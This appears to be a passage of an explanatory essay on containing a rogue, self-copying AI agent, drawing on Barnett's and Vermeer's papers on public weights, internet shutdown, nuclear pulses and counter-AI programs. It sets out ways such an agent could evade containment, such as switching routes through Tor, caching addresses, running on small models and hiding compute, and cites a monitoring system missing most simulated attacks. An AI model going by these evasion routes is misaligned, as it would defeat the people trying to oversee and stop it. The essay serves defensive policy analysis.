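A self-sufficient agent needs a network to copy itself to new machines, coordinate its copies and earn money. An internet provider could limit the agent's spread and reach by discarding all traffic to and from the address it uses, but the agent could keep working on the machine it already occupied.

The provider also has to recognise the agent's traffic, most of which would be encrypted and might look like any other customer's. Tor, a volunteer network that passes traffic through several computers to hide its origin, makes this harder. A provider can usually see that a customer is using Tor but not which sites they visit. Blocking Tor would also cut off journalists and dissidents who rely on it. An agent could switch routes in seconds, whereas providers in several countries might need days to agree on what to block.

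### When the weights are public and the hardware is scattered

These measures become much less effective once a model's weights are public. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. Authorities could prevent a dangerous model from being trained by watching a limited number of large sites, but they would have to watch far more small ones to stop people or agents from running it afterwards.

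Deleting the model would not fully solve the problem either. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. A fast data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second can copy that in about 17 minutes. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett concludes that a developer might be unable to prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

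Most AI chips, measured by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. But legal sales and smuggling are increasing the number elsewhere, and smuggled chips may not appear in any official record. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that monitoring data centres faced no technological hurdles, but that no working prototype existed for monitoring or restricting personal computers.

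Barnett considers the release of an autonomous model almost impossible to reverse. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, and his paper argues for keeping that option open. He acknowledges that some agents might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm.

### The most extreme options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer finds no reliable option.

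One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could destroy electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, many computers might survive, because a metal building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold. Barnett adds that some data centres have special shielding.

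The pulses could also wreck the power grids and computers people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which has no single switch. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Turn off the root servers of the domain name system.** Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States, so this might be the easiest of the three. But other servers store earlier answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An agent that had saved the IP addresses it needed could carry on.
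- **Make the largest networks stop announcing their routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the main backbone companies withdrew this information, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable agent might find routes through smaller networks.
- **Disconnect the cables.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other paths.

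Shutting down the internet would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. At best it would contain the agent, and people would then have to find and clean the infected machines without the internet to coordinate the work.

Vermeer also considers fighting the agent with other AI programs. One kind would spread between computers and use up the processing power the agent needed. Another would hunt for copies of the agent and delete them. Its owners could give it whole data centres, a clear advantage over the rogue agent, which would have to find computers wherever it could. But it might need so much independence to win that people lost control of it too. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative.

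If the agent used a known open-weight model, defenders could at least study an identical copy for weaknesses.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to an agent that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better when defenders know where the agent is. Even if nobody can remove the agent, people can still limit the damage. Barnett and colleagues suggest fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to stop one failure from causing others.

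### Why early action is easier

The operator of a data centre can turn off an agent that runs only there. Once the agent spreads, defenders have to remove copies faster than it makes them. Suppose the number of copies doubles every week and defenders then remove 60 per cent. Ten copies become 20, of which 8 survive, so the total falls by a fifth each week. If defenders removed only 40 per cent, 12 would survive and the total would rise by a fifth each week.

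The starting number matters even when defenders are winning. At the 60 per cent rate, they would need about 11 weeks to reduce ten copies to less than one, and would remove 12 copies in the first week. With 10,000 copies, they would need about 42 weeks and would remove 12,000 in the first week. The figures are invented, and a real agent might change its methods as defenders learned to find it, but they show why a delay of a few weeks could add months to the work.

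People can act early only if they notice the problem early, which is difficult even inside an AI company. Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the system reliably caught only eight of the attacks and never caught 20 of them. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

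Barnett adds that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model is too dangerous to contain. He therefore recommends acting before the evidence is clear. For example, governments could require new AI chips to confirm their location in order to work, and encourage small buyers to rent processors from large cloud companies instead of owning them.

He considers the drawbacks of these rules relatively small, but they would restrict many people who had done nothing wrong and give a few cloud companies more power over everyone else's computing. Vermeer's advice to agree on a response with other countries beforehand is easier to accept, because little would be lost if the crisis never came.

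### Whether computing power will stay scarce enough

The main argument for optimism is that a powerful agent would always need a lot of computing power, which is expensive and hard to hide. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if developers improve models mainly by having them do more computation each time they run. A copy of the weights would then be less useful to anyone without many processors, so open-weight models and stolen weights would matter less.

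Ord's later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says they would matter only "somewhat" less. Both versions also predict less need for power-intensive data centres, which could make the computing harder to find.

How much computing power an agent needs depends on the model. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s. Two standard eight-processor servers would be enough, and a small company could rent those without attracting attention. A thousand separate copies would need about 13,000 processors, which chip makers and cloud companies ought to notice. But a single copy can run many agents at once, so counting processors gives only a rough idea of how many agents are running.

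Smaller models weaken the argument further. Qwen2.5-32B, which copied itself in the 2025 trials described earlier, has about 32 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming graphics card, though compression can make a model less capable. Those trials do not show that a model this small could find its own computers or survive a determined search.

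Air and colleagues expect the hardware barrier to fall as small open-weight models improve and developers find more efficient ways to run them. An agent could also switch to a smaller model or train one to imitate a larger model. Ansari reports that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train it.

Training is also becoming more efficient, though the exact rate is unknown. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a training run that first needed 10,000 processors would need about 1,100 at the slow end of that range and three at the fast end. These estimates concern training, so they do not directly measure how much hardware a finished model needs to run.

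Scarce computing power therefore seems to limit how large a population of agents can grow more than whether one can survive. An agent that stays small is harder to find, but it has less capacity to do harm or to replace the copies it loses. That trade-off will protect people less as small models become more capable. No public test has established how small a model could be and still keep itself running while people try to stop it.
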